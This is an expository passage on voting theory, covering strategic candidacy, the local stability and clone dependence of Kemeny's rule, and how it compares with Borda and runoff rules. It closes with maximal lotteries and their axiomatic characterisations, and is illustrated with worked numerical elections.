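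Grether and Plott's theorem says that a rule must have a dictator if its choices from these sets are consistent with each other, depend only on voters' preferences among those running, and never include a candidate when all voters prefer the same other candidate. For a rule with one winner, strong candidate stability supplies the consistency. The remaining task is to show that the rule respects every unanimous preference, when the unanimity axiom covers only a unanimous first choice. Ehlers and Weymark do this as follows:

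1. Suppose that every voter prefers *x* to *y*, but *y* wins when everyone runs.
2. Remove a third candidate, *z*. By strong candidate stability, *y* still wins.
3. Move *z* to the bottom of every ballot and let *z* run again. The winner must be *y* or *z*. If anyone else won, *z* would be a loser whose withdrawal made *y* win.
4. Do the same with each of the other candidates. At every stage the winner is *y* or one of the candidates moved to the bottom, and never *x*.
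5. At the end, every voter ranks *x* first, but *x* does not win. This contradicts unanimity.

A similar argument covers elections with one candidate missing, and Grether and Plott's theorem then gives the dictator.

When some candidates also vote, each ranks themselves first, so a unanimous first choice may be impossible. Dutta and colleagues therefore strengthen unanimity by ignoring the first place that each losing candidate gives themselves. With this change, strong candidate stability again implies a dictator, who cannot be a candidate. If every voter is a candidate, no rule satisfies the conditions.

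In this setting, candidate stability is weaker than strong candidate stability and no longer forces a dictator. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998), in an earlier draft of their article, give an example with three candidates, who all vote, and one outside voter. If two candidates run, the outsider chooses between them. If all three run, the outsider only decides which two face each other first. The candidates then vote between those two, and again between the winner and the third candidate. This procedure is not a realistic model for elections. Ehlers and Weymark report that candidate stability is still incompatible with a mild form of unanimity combined with a monotonicity condition that many common rules satisfy.

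### When candidates decide whether to run

The theorem shows that some candidate can sometimes gain by withdrawing, but not whether the candidates' decisions to run or withdraw ever reach a stable outcome. In the 13-voter election under Kemeny's rule, *a* wins if all three run, and *c* wins if *b* withdraws. If *b* prefers *c* to *a*, then *b* will withdraw and have no reason to return, but if *b* prefers *a* to *c*, all three will stay in.

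There is also a stable arrangement that keeps the original winner, whatever *b* prefers. If only *a* and *b* run, *a* wins, and *c* gains nothing by entering because *a* would still win.

Lang and colleagues studied candidates' decisions about whether to run under a range of voting rules. They assume that the number of voters is odd, that candidates don't vote, and that each candidate ranks themselves first and knows who would win from each possible field. A field is stable if no candidate can get a result they prefer by changing their own decision to run or stay out.

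If there is a Condorcet winner, then under any Condorcet rule a field of candidates is stable exactly when that winner runs. In such a field, no group of candidates can gain by changing their decisions together either, so withdrawal deals are pointless, unlike in the French presidential election of 2017, when the centrist François Bayrou withdrew to help Emmanuel Macron reach the second round.

Without a Condorcet winner, the results depend on the rule and the number of candidates:

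| Rule | Most candidates for which some stable field always exists | Most candidates for which a stable field always keeps the original winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 2 |
| Instant-runoff | 3 | 3 |
| Borda | 4 | 3 |
| Maximin | 4 | 3 |
| Copeland | no limit | no limit |

Two of their general results cover Kemeny's rule, which is not among the rules they analysed. With three candidates, a rule has a stable field that keeps the original winner if it always elects a majority's first choice and never elects a Condorcet loser. Kemeny's rule meets both conditions. With four candidates, every Condorcet rule has some stable field, though the winner may not be the original one.

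With four candidates, the maximin winner can lose when another candidate is removed, because maximin sometimes elects a Condorcet loser. In Lang and colleagues' example, this candidate wins only when all four run or when it runs alone, in which case everyone else would want to enter. Kemeny's rule cannot fail in this way because it never elects a Condorcet loser.

The guarantee for Copeland's rule comes from a field made up of the original winner and every candidate the winner beats. The winner is the Condorcet winner of this field, so nobody can gain by leaving. Because the field includes everyone the winner beats, the winner's Copeland score is as high as it was in the full election. An outsider who joined could win only with a score that would also have won the full election. However, if all the candidates start in the race and change their minds about running one at a time, they may never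 reach this field.

When candidates can enter and withdraw in groups, there may be no stable field. Suppose the ballots are abc, bca and cab, a tie-break elects *a* when all three run, and each candidate shares the preferences of the voter who ranks them first. Then *b* withdraws so that *c*, whom *b* prefers to *a*, wins. Next, *a* withdraws and *b* returns, so that *b* beats *c*, which both *a* and *b* prefer. Then *a* returns and wins, which restarts the cycle. Every other field is also unstable. Lang and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of candidates from three up, under any rule that follows the majority between two candidates and is unaffected by adding a candidate whom all voters rank last. Kemeny's rule meets both conditions.

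### Is a candidate in a cycle irrelevant?

Eric Maskin defends Condorcet voting in a primer for the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government, partly on the principle that if the serious choice is between two candidates, voters' feelings about a third should not matter. Kemeny's rule seems to violate this principle in the 13-voter election. Seven of the 13 voters prefer *c* to *a*, so *c* would win if only those two ran, but *a* wins because *b* is also running.

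But electing *b* or *c* instead would overrule a larger majority, whose voters could make the same complaint. The principle also assumes that one can tell which two candidates are serious. In a cycle, each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, so the majorities alone don't identify an outsider.

In Condorcet's model of votes as fallible judgements, the votes comparing *b* with *a* and *c* are also evidence about whether *a* is better than *c*. If voters are right 60 per cent of the time and all rankings were equally likely beforehand, the 7 to 6 vote between *a* and *c*, taken alone, gives *c* a 60 per cent chance of being better. When all three pairs are taken into account, *a* is better than *c* with probability 73 per cent. The votes are evidence that *a* is better than *b* and strong evidence that *b* is better than *c*, and together these outweigh *c*'s one-vote majority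 over *a*. On this view, the best estimate changes when *b* is removed from the ballots because information is lost.

That defence works only if a true ranking exists. Holliday and Pacuit offer a defence that doesn't require one, under the heading "The Fallacy of IIA". They distinguish one candidate's advantage over another, which depends only on how voters rank those two, from the standard that the advantage must meet to count as a defeat. That standard can depend on the whole election, just as whether someone counts as tall depends on who else is being considered.

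Their example needs only three voters, with ballots abc, bac and cab. Candidate *a* beats both rivals and *b* beats *c*, so we can readily say that *a* defeats *b*. If the second voter now swaps *a* and *c*, the ballots become abc, bca and cab. Every voter still ranks *a* and *b* as before, but the majorities now form a balanced cycle, and a rule that treats voters and candidates alike cannot place *a* above *b*. Patty and Penn had defended Arrow's condition by arguing that it is equivalent to an appealing one, under which a voter who swaps two adjacent candidates can affect only the collective order of those two. Holliday and Pacuit reply that this argument overlooks how a single swap can create a cycle.

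The example shows that a fair rule must sometimes let a third candidate affect the comparison of two others, but not how much influence the third should have. The majorities cancel in a balanced cycle and all the candidates tie, but the margins in the 13-voter election are unequal, and Kemeny's rule uses them to pick a winner. Someone could accept the argument and still think the 13-voter election should end in a tie.

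Maskin proposed weakening Arrow's condition so that it applies only when each voter also keeps the same candidates between *x* and *y*. Borda's rule satisfies this version. But adding *d* directly below *a* on Condorcet's 81 ballots changed the Borda winner from *b* to *a*, so a rule can satisfy the weaker condition and still let a near copy of a candidate change the winner.

In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit propose their own replacement, immunity to spoilers, which takes into account whether voters prefer the newcomer. If *a* would win without *b*, and a majority prefers *a* to *b*, then adding *b* must not make anyone other than *a* or *b* win. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) uses this condition as an axiom to characterise a Condorcet rule for five candidates. The 13-voter election does not violate the condition, because *c* wins without *b*, but *b* beats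 *c* by 11 to 2. That majority gives *b* a strong claim to affect *c*'s chances.

With three candidates, every Condorcet rule is immune to spoilers in this sense, because a candidate who wins without *b* and also beats *b* is the Condorcet winner. Kemeny's rule is not immune with four candidates. Suppose *a* beats *c* by 5 votes, *c* beats *d* by 3, and *d* beats *a* by 1. The Kemeny ranking is *acd*, which overrules only the majority for *d* over *a*. Now *b* enters, losing to *a* by 9 votes and to *d* by 5, and beating *c* by 5.

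| Majorities overruled | Best ranking with *a* first | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | adbc | dabc |
| *d* over *a*, margin 1 | yes | no |
| *c* over *d*, margin 3 | yes | yes |
| Total margin overruled | 4 | 3 |

Candidate *b* creates a second cycle, in which *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d*, and *d* beats *b*. The narrowest majority in this cycle is for *c* over *d*, and overruling it breaks the original cycle as well. Keeping *a* first would also mean overruling the majority for *d* over *a*. So *d* wins, although *a* would have won without *b* and beats *b* by the widest margin in the election. Maximin still elects *a*, whose only defeat is by a single vote.

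## Removing candidates from the top or bottom of a ranking

A rule that elects one winner cannot ignore the departure of every loser, because of majority cycles. Kemeny's rule does ignore some departures, and which ones depends on where the candidate stands in the collective ranking. In the 13-voter election, where that ranking is abc:

- If *c*, in last place, leaves, *a* stays above *b*, by 8 votes to 5.
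- If *a*, in first place, leaves, *b* stays above *c*, by 11 to 2.
- If *b*, in the middle, leaves, *c* moves above *a*, by 7 to 6.

The first two results rely on local stability. This property requires any group of consecutive candidates in the collective ranking to keep its order when all other candidates are removed and each voter ranks the remaining ones in the same order as before. In the ranking abc, *a* and *b* are consecutive, as are *b* and *c*, but *a* and *c* are not.

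If a hiring committee's first choice declines the job, Kemeny's rule lets the committee go down its list without a recount. Borda's ranking of the same 13 ballots is *bac*, so if *b* declines, *a* is next on the list, although a majority prefers *c* to *a*.

### Why Kemeny's rule is locally stable

If a group of candidates is consecutive in a Kemeny ranking, their order there is a Kemeny ranking of those candidates alone. Every other candidate is above all of them or below all of them, so reordering the group changes the ranking's total distance to the ballots only through the pairs within the group. If another order disagreed with fewer votes on those pairs, using it in the full ranking would lower the total, and the original would not have been a Kemeny ranking.

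If another order of the members is equally good, it can replace the first, and the full ranking is still a Kemeny ranking. When there are ties, local stability also requires this.

The proof works for any rule that adds up a separate penalty for each pair of candidates, so Slater's rule, which overrules as few majorities as possible, is locally stable too. The squared version of Kemeny's rule is not locally stable. When three voters cast abc and two cast bca, it returns bac, but if *c* leaves, it ranks *a* above *b* because *a* wins by 3 to 2. Local stability therefore gives a reason to prefer the median (Kemeny's rule) to the mean (the squared version), which consistency did not.

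Removing a candidate from the middle of a Kemeny ranking can move the winner to last place. Suppose *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* and *b* beats *d*, all by 5 votes, while *d* beats *a* by 3 and *a* beats *c* by 1. The Kemeny ranking is abcd, which overrules only the majority for *d* over *a*. If *b* is removed, the other three form a cycle whose narrowest majority is the one for *a* over *c*. Kemeny's rule overrules that majority, and the ranking becomes cda.

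### Six options in a legislature

In 1988, Young illustrated the value of local stability with the example of a 100-member legislature considering six options. Each entry in the table is the number of members who prefer the row option to the column option.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 51 | 54 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 285 |
| *b* | 49 | – | 68 | 56 | 52 | 58 | 283 |
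| *c* | 46 | 32 | – | 70 | 66 | 75 | 289 |
| *d* | 42 | 44 | 30 | – | 41 | 64 | 221 |
| *e* | 40 | 48 | 34 | 59 | – | 34 | 215 |
| *f* | 38 | 42 | 25 | 36 | 66 | – | 207 |

Borda's rule ranks the options *cabdef*. Although *d*, *e* and *f* each lose to *a*, *b* and *c*, removing them reverses the order of the top three. The scores become 117 for *b*, 105 for *a* and 78 for *c*, so Borda's rule returns *bac*.

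Removing *f* alone is enough. Option *c* gets 75 votes against *f*, while *a* gets 62 and *b* only 58. Without those votes, *b* leads with 225 points, followed by *a* with 223 and *c* with 214. Supporters of *c* therefore have a reason to propose *f*, even if they know it cannot pass.

Option *a* beats every other option, *b* beats every option except *a*, and *c* beats *d*, *e* and *f*, which form a cycle. Kemeny's rule overrules the narrowest majority in the cycle, *e* over *d*, and returns the ranking abcdfe. When *d*, *e* and *f* are removed, the rule still ranks the others abc.

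### Young's second characterisation

In the same article, Young proved that Kemeny's rule is the only ranking rule with all of these properties:

- anonymity,
- neutrality,
- unanimity, which means that if all voters cast the same ballot, that ballot is the only result,
- ranking consistency,
- local stability.

None of these axioms mentions majorities, but together they imply the Condorcet condition for neighbours from Young and Levenglick's theorem of 1978.

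With only two candidates, *x* and *y*, the rule must be majority rule. If equal numbers of voters prefer each, anonymity and neutrality require the rule to return both xy and yx. If *x* leads by *k* votes, the voters can be divided into an evenly split group and *k* voters who all prefer *x*. The rule returns both rankings for the first group and, by unanimity, only xy for the second. By ranking consistency, it then returns only xy for all the voters together.

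Suppose *x* and *y* are adjacent in a longer ranking that the rule returns. Because they form an unbroken stretch, local stability requires their order to be a result when only those two run. The rule therefore cannot place *y* directly above *x* if a majority prefers *x* to *y*. If the two tie, both orders are results for the pair alone, so the rule must also return the full ranking with the two exchanged. These are the two clauses of the Condorcet condition, and the 1978 theorem completes the argument.

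The rule that reverses every Kemeny ranking satisfies all the conditions except unanimity. Slater's rule fails only ranking consistency, and Borda's rule fails only local stability.

*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* states the theorem using independence at the top and at the bottom instead of local stability. These conditions require that removing the first or last candidate leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. Together they are equivalent to local stability, because removing candidates from the two ends one at a time can isolate any unbroken stretch of the ranking. Separating them is useful because many rules satisfy only one.

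### Candidates too weak to matter

If every member of a group beats every candidate outside it head-to-head, the extended Condorcet criterion implies that every Kemeny ranking places the whole group above everyone else. Local stability then implies that the group's members are ranked in the same order as if nobody else ran. Outsiders can therefore enter or leave without affecting that order, as long as they lose to every member of the group.

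Saari and Merlin (2000), in *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule*, divide the candidates into the smallest groups of this kind, which they call layers. They prove that if no two candidates tie head to head, removing a candidate from one layer doesn't change the Kemeny order within any other layer. In the legislature, *a*, *b* and *c* each form their own layer, and *d*, *e* and *f* form the fourth. If *f* leaves, *e* moves above *d*, but the first three places stay the same.

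Saari and Merlin also show that a layer with more than one member has at least three, and that each member belongs to a three-way cycle. Removing a losing candidate can therefore change the Kemeny winner only if the loser and the winner are both in the first layer. Ties weaken this guarantee. If the members of the leading group beat or tie every outsider, at least one Kemeny ranking puts the group on top, as *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) notes, but others may not.

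Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, call a candidate whom every voter ranks last a unanimous loser. They ask that removing such a candidate never change who wins. They point out that a terrible option is easy to add in some settings, such as rankings of wines or athletes. Kemeny's rule meets this requirement because a unanimous loser loses to every other candidate.

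Kondratev and Ianovski call the requirement fairly weak, yet some well-known rules fail it. Antiplurality elects the candidate with the fewest last places. A unanimous loser takes every last place, so all the other candidates tie with none. Nanson's rule removes every candidate whose Borda score is average or lower, recounts, and repeats. A unanimous loser lowers the average, so candidates who would otherwise have been removed in the first round can survive and sometimes change the outcome.

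### Copies of a candidate

Similar candidates are harder to deal with than weak ones. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) recounts the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, which the Democrat won with 116,677 votes. His two main rivals, a Republican and an independent who had lost the Republican primary, received 182,442 votes between them.

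Candidates in a set are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding or removing a clone should not affect whether one of the clones wins, or whether any particular outsider does. Kemeny's rule fails this requirement, called independence of clones.

Suppose near-copies of *c* join the 13-voter election, and every voter ranks them next to *c*. Each copy loses to *b* by 9 votes and beats *a* by 1. The best ranking with *a* on top is *a*, then *b*, then *c* and the copies. It overrules the majorities that prefer *c* and each copy to *a*, each by a margin of 1. The best ranking with *b* on top puts *a* last and overrules only the majority for *a* over *b*, which has a margin of 3.

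| Number of *c* candidates | Margin overruled with *a* first | Margin overruled with *b* first | Kemeny winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | *a* |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | *a* |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | *a* and *b* tie |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | *b* |

The copies don't help *c* or the two voters who rank *c* first, because those voters rank *b* last. The five voters who cast bca gain, so *b*'s supporters would have a reason to nominate the copies. If the margins are closer together, one copy is enough. For example, when five voters cast abc, four cast bca and four cast cab, *a* wins, but adding a second *c* makes *b* the winner.

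Local stability does not prevent this, because it protects the result only from candidates who finish at the top or bottom of the ranking. A single *c* finishes last, but four of them finish between *b* and *a*. Nobody can tell in advance whether a new candidate will affect the result.

Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies Young's five axioms, and it is not independent of clones, so no rule can satisfy all five axioms and independence of clones. One option is to give up ranking consistency, as ranked pairs does. Ranked pairs still elects *a* when there are four copies of *c*. It first accepts the larger majorities, for *b* over each copy and for *a* over *b*, and then skips the majorities for the copies over *a* because they would complete a cycle.

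Ranked pairs is also locally stable if no two margins are equal. It skips a majority for *y* over *x* only when larger majorities already form a chain from *x* to *y*, and the other candidates in that chain are ranked between the two. Any stretch of the ranking that contains *x* and *y* also contains those candidates, so the rule skips the same majority when only the candidates in that stretch are running. Equal margins cause problems, however. Berker and colleagues note that ranked pairs is independent of clones with one particular way of breaking ties, but not if it returns every outcome that some tie-break would produce.

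### Saari and Merlin's objection

Saari and Merlin accept that Kemeny's rule is remarkably stable when candidates drop out, but argue that it achieves this by partly ignoring that voters' rankings are transitive, meaning that a voter who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*.

Their main example has 19 voters, but exactly the same margins as the 13-voter election. They split these margins into an even cycle, in which all three majorities are equal, and a remainder:

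| | *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* | *c* over *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Even cycle | 4⅓ | 4⅓ | 4⅓ |
| Remainder | −1⅓ | 4⅔ | −3⅓ |

In the remainder, *b* leads *a* by 1⅓ and *a* leads *c* by 3⅓, which add up to *b*'s lead of 4⅔ over *c*. The remainder therefore gives Borda's ranking, bac. The even cycle affects Kemeny's rule, which returns abc, but not Borda scores, because each candidate in the cycle gains as much against one rival as it loses against the other.

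The ballots abc, bca and cab produce a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1. Three irrational voters, two with those cyclic preferences and one with the reverse, would produce the same pairwise counts. A rule that uses only these counts must give both groups the same result. Saari and Merlin conclude that Kemeny's rule lets voters who do not exist influence the result, and they call this an "unacceptable tradeoff" until someone provides a persuasive argument for it.

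Saari and Merlin also treat the criticism of Borda's rule as an argument against removing candidates. Four voters with the ballots abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc balance each other, so Borda's rule declares a four-way tie. If *d* leaves, the ballots become abc, bca, cab and abc, which gives *a* a new advantage. Saari and Merlin therefore trust Borda's result for the full set of candidates more than its result for any smaller set. On this view, cabdef is the right ranking for Young's legislature, and removing the weak options distorts it.

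A supporter of Kemeny's rule has two good replies. First, Borda scores come from the same pairwise table, so Borda's rule cannot distinguish voters with transitive preferences from voters with cyclic ones either. It just gives the cyclic part of the table no weight. Second, using only the table does not imply that voters are irrational. In the Mallows model, every voter casts a transitive ranking, and the Kemeny ranking is still the most likely to be correct. If that model is right, the ballots contain no information about the true ranking beyond what is in the table.

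The only part of the objection that remains is the older question of whether balanced cycles should cancel out. Saari and Merlin are right that the stability involves a tradeoff, since a rule cannot satisfy Young's axioms and also ignore the cyclic part of the margins. But someone who rejects cancellation will not see that as a drawback.

Their complaint about sudden jumps is harder to answer. Suppose 400 voters rank the candidates abc, 400 rank them cab and 200 rank them bca. Kemeny's rule gives a tie between abc and cab, so *c* could come last or first. If one voter switches from abc to cab, *c* comes first, and a switch the other way puts *c* last. Borda's rule returns acb in all three cases.

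The disagreement between Kemeny's rule and Borda's rule has limits. Saari and Merlin prove that each rule always ranks the other's winner above the other's last-place candidate. In the legislature, for example, Borda's rule puts the Kemeny winner *a* above *e*, which Kemeny's rule ranks last, and Kemeny's rule puts the Borda winner *c* above *f*, which Borda's rule ranks last. No other scoring rule has any such relationship with Kemeny's. With plurality, for example, for any two rankings there is an election in which Kemeny's rule returns one and plurality returns the other.

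### Rules that are stable only at the bottom

Listing the candidates in reverse order of elimination turns instant-runoff voting into a ranking rule. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer study runoff scoring rules, which build a ranking in this way from any system of points, in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*. Instant-runoff voting uses plurality scores, Baldwin's rule uses Borda scores, and Coombs' rule removes the candidate with the most last-place votes.

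These rules are independent at the bottom because, after the first removal, the count continues as if that candidate had never run. They also satisfy consistency at the bottom, which concerns only who comes last. Kemeny's rule fails consistency at the bottom. If every ballot in the 53-voter election is reversed, it ranks *a* last in both districts but *c* last in the merged electorate.

Freeman and colleagues prove that, among anonymous and neutral ranking rules that satisfy a mild continuity condition, the runoff scoring rules are exactly those with both consistency and independence at the bottom. Consistency at the bottom means that the rule for choosing the last candidate satisfies winner consistency, so by Smith's and Young's theorems that rule must use scores. Independence at the bottom then determines the rest of the ranking one place at a time.

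Further axioms distinguish individual runoff scoring rules. Baldwin's is the only one that always ranks a Condorcet winner first, and Coombs' is the only one that always returns a ranking cast by more than half the voters. Instant-runoff is the only one that is independent of clones and, when all voters cast the same ballot, includes that ballot among its results. When it eliminates a clone, that clone's first places pass to the other clones, so the last one left has all the support that a single candidate would have had. Smith had already proved that every rule in the family has the same defect: moving a candidate up on some ballots can lower that candidate's place in the result.

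*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* compares these rules with Kemeny's:

| | Kemeny | Borda | Instant-runoff | Coombs | Baldwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence at the top | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Independence at the bottom | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Consistency at the bottom | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Condorcet winner first | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Independence of clones | no | no | yes | no | no |

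Baldwin's rule is stable only when candidates are removed from the bottom of the ranking, and the legislature example shows how removing them from the top can reorder the rest. The rule removes *f*, *d*, *e* and *c* in that order, and *a* then beats *b* by 51 to 49, so the ranking is abcedf. But if *a*, *b* and *c* leave, the scores are 105 for *d*, 102 for *f* and 93 for *e*, and the ranking of the last three changes from edf to dfe. Kemeny's rule ranks them dfe in both cases. The change matters if people will use the lower places, though it hardly matters if the only aim is to choose a winner.

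Other rules are stable only when candidates are removed from the top of the ranking. They repeatedly put the candidate with the highest score in the highest free place, then recompute the scores without that candidate. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* characterises these rules by reversing every ballot and applying Freeman and colleagues' theorem.

The University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, have used elimination by Borda score, although Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was complicated and expensive. In *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, Goto and Nakada (2026) characterise Baldwin's and Nanson's rules together by modifying Young's axioms for Borda's rule. Their rules return a single ranking in which candidates may tie. Goto and Nakada derive Condorcet's principle, which Freeman and colleagues assume.

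One of their axioms, bottom independence, requires that the candidates in last place not affect the order of the others. Another, weak faithfulness, requires that a lone voter's favourite not come last. Baldwin's rule also satisfies their version of consistency at the bottom, but Nanson's rule satisfies only a weaker version.

Goto and Nakada defend the weaker version with the example of a public building that could get a lift, stairs or neither. Suppose wheelchair users, as a group, rank the lift first and the other two options equal last, while everyone else ranks the lift first, stairs second and neither last. Full consistency at the bottom requires the merged group to put "neither" alone in last place. But one might reasonably hold that stairs alone are just as bad, because they exclude some people, and the weaker version allows the merged group to rank the two options equal last.

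A further axiom, dummy exclusion, requires that a candidate who ties head to head with every rival be ranked last. Kemeny's rule allows such a candidate to take any place. Suppose *a* beats *b*, and *c* ties with both. Nanson's rule satisfies dummy exclusion and puts *a* first, with *b* and *c* tied for last. Baldwin's rule removes only *b* in the first round, which leaves *a* and *c* tied for first.

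## Rules that return a lottery or a set of winners

Kemeny's rule reconciles Condorcet's principle with consistency by returning a ranking instead of a winner. A rule can also return a set of candidates who all remain in contention, or a lottery, which gives each candidate a probability of winning and picks one by random draw. Such rules can meet requirements that no single-winner rule can meet, but one candidate must still be chosen in the end.

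### Nominating candidates at random

Suppose two parties each nominate one of the three candidates in the 13-voter election, without knowing whom the other will nominate. Each party's payoff is its nominee's margin over the other's nominee. Each candidate loses to one of the others, so a party whose choice is predictable can expect to lose. The best plan is to choose at random, as in rock, paper, scissors.

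A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy in this game. If it gives each candidate *x* the probability *p*(*x*), then for every candidate *y*

sum, over all candidates *x*, of *p*(*x*) × (margin of *x* over *y*) ≥ 0

In other words, a candidate drawn from the lottery has an expected margin of at least zero against any opponent. In the 13-voter election, the maximal lottery gives *a* a probability of 9/13, *b* 1/13 and *c* 3/13, and it ties with each candidate:

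| Opponent | Expected margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| *a* | 1/13 × (−3) + 3/13 × 1 = 0 |
| *b* | 9/13 × 3 + 3/13 × (−9) = 0 |
| *c* | 9/13 × (−1) + 1/13 × 9 = 0 |

In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Candidate *a* gets a high probability when *b* beats *c* by a large margin, because only *c* beats *a*, and nominating *c* risks losing heavily to *b*.

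Germain Kreweras proposed these lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every election has at least one. If the number of voters is odd, there is exactly one. A computer can find it quickly by linear programming, even in elections where finding a Kemeny ranking would take too long.

### Condorcet winners, mergers and departures

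Maximal lotteries have three properties that follow almost directly from the definition.

A maximal lottery always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. The Condorcet winner has a positive expected margin over any lottery that gives its rivals some probability, so no such lottery is maximal.

If a lottery is maximal for each of two electorates, it is also maximal for the merged electorate, because its expected margin against each candidate is at least zero in both electorates and margins add up when electorates merge.

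A maximal lottery remains maximal when a candidate with zero probability leaves, because it still does not lose to any remaining candidate. In the four-candidate election where adding *b* changed the Kemeny winner from *a* to *d*, the maximal lottery without *b* gives *a* 3/9, *c* 1/9 and *d* 5/9. This lottery beats *b* by 47/9 votes on average, so when *b* enters, *b* gets no probability and the others keep theirs.

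This protection does not apply when a candidate with a small probability of winning withdraws. In the 13-voter election, *b* has a probability of only 1/13, but if *b* withdraws, *c* wins for certain and *a*'s probability drops from 9/13 to zero.

### Why the impossibility proofs do not apply

The 53-voter election showed that no Condorcet rule for choosing winners can be consistent. The margins in its first district are double those in the 13-voter election, so the maximal lottery is again 9/13, 1/13 and 3/13. In the second district, *a* is the Condorcet winner and wins for certain. Because the two districts have different maximal lotteries, consistency doesn't restrict the result in the merged electorate, where *c* wins for certain.

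To repair the proof, one would need a second district that also returns the lottery 9/13, 1/13 and 3/13. Every such district has margins in the same proportions as the first, has the same cycle in reverse, or has no majorities at all. Merging it with the first district gives margins in those proportions again, so the merged electorate never has a Condorcet winner.

A three-way tie would not have avoided the contradiction, because *a* alone would still count as a winning outcome, whereas the only winning outcome under maximal lotteries in a cycle is a mixture of the candidates.

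This form of consistency is slightly weaker than the equation used for choice rules, because the merged electorate may have additional maximal lotteries. Suppose three voters cast abc, bca and cab, and three others cast the reverse ballots. Each group has only one maximal lottery, which gives a, b and c equal probabilities, but in the merged electorate all pairs tie and every lottery is maximal. The full equation holds whenever the merged electorate has a single maximal lottery. Condorcet rules that choose winners cannot satisfy even the weaker form, so the weakening does not explain why maximal lotteries avoid the impossibility.

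### The axioms behind maximal lotteries

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) proved that two axioms characterise maximal lotteries. Here *f*(*P*) is the set of lotteries that a rule returns for the ballots *P*.

- **Population-consistency:** every lottery in both *f*(*P*) and *f*(*Q*) is also in *f*(*P* + *Q*).
- **Composition-consistency:** if a set of clones replaces a single candidate, the other candidates keep their probabilities. Each clone's probability is the replaced candidate's probability multiplied by the probability the clone would have if only the clones were running.

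Adding copies of *c* to the 13-voter election, which can make *b* the Kemeny winner, therefore leaves *a* with 9/13 and *b* with 1/13. The copies share the remaining 3/13, and if one of them beats all the other copies, it gets all 3/13.

The first part of composition-consistency, which concerns the other candidates' probabilities, is called cloning-consistency. If Condorcet's principle is added as an axiom, cloning-consistency can replace composition-consistency in the theorem.

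Two other rules show that neither main axiom is redundant. Random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, is population-consistent. It is not composition-consistent, because it divides the clones' probability by counting only the voters who put a clone first. The rule that computes the maximal lottery from the cubes of the margins is composition-consistent, but it fails population-consistency when there are four or more candidates.

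| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 69% | 8% | 23% |
| Random dictatorship | 46% | 38% | 15% |
| Maximal lottery on cubed margins | 96% | 0.1% | 4% |

The original theorem describes an election only by the share of voters who cast each ballot. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, proved it for ordinary electorates with a finite number of voters. They assume that any mixture of two acceptable lotteries is also acceptable, and they add four conditions:

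- **Homogeneity:** copying every ballot the same number of times changes nothing.
- **Faithfulness:** with one voter and two candidates, the rule does not simply elect the candidate whom the voter likes less.
- **Continuity:** if *p* is the only result whenever a fixed group joins any number of copies of an electorate, then *p* is among the results for that electorate alone.
- **Resolvability:** if the rule returns several lotteries, some single additional ballot would leave only one.

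Under these conditions, no rule that returns sets of winners satisfies both population-consistency and cloning-consistency, and only maximal lotteries satisfy both population-consistency and composition-consistency. It is unknown whether the second result needs homogeneity, but it does need infinitely many potential candidates. If there are finitely many, but at least five, another rule also satisfies the axioms. It returns every maximal lottery and occasionally other lotteries.

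### When voting can still hurt a favourite

Moulin proved that any Condorcet rule that returns a single winner must, with four or more candidates, sometimes give a voter a worse result for voting than for abstaining. Whether this can happen under a rule that returns a lottery depends on how voters compare lotteries. In *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer compare two lotteries by drawing one candidate from each, and a voter prefers the lottery that is more likely to produce the candidate they like better.

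Let *p* be the lottery if a group of voters takes part, and *q* the lottery if they stay at home. Each member's gain from voting can be measured as the probability that *p* produces the better candidate minus the probability that *q* does. Under maximal lotteries, the group's total gain is never negative. The expected margin of *p* over *q* is at least zero when everyone votes and at most zero without the group. Only the group's ballots differ between the two cases, so on balance they must favour *p* or be neutral.

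For a single voter, this means that voting is at least as likely to produce a better candidate as a worse one. Staying at home therefore cannot give a higher expected utility for every set of values that fits the voter's ranking. It may still do so for some sets of values, as the 11-voter election where Kemeny's rule violated participation shows. Two voters with the ballot adbc join:

| Probability | *a* | *d* | *b* | *c* |
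|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 voters | 3/11 | 3/11 | 5/11 | 0 |
| 13 voters | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 0 |

If we draw one candidate from each lottery, the newcomers prefer the new result with probability one third, prefer the old one with probability one third, and get the same candidate otherwise, so by this standard voting leaves them no worse off. But their votes cut the chances of their favourite, *a*, from 27 to 11 per cent, so if they care only about electing *a*, they would have done better not to vote.

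Every homogeneous Condorcet rule that returns a single lottery and satisfies this version of participation must return a maximal lottery. To see why, suppose such a rule returns a lottery *p* that is not maximal, so that some candidate *x* has a positive expected margin over *p*.

1. Copy the electorate many times. By homogeneity, the result is still *p*.
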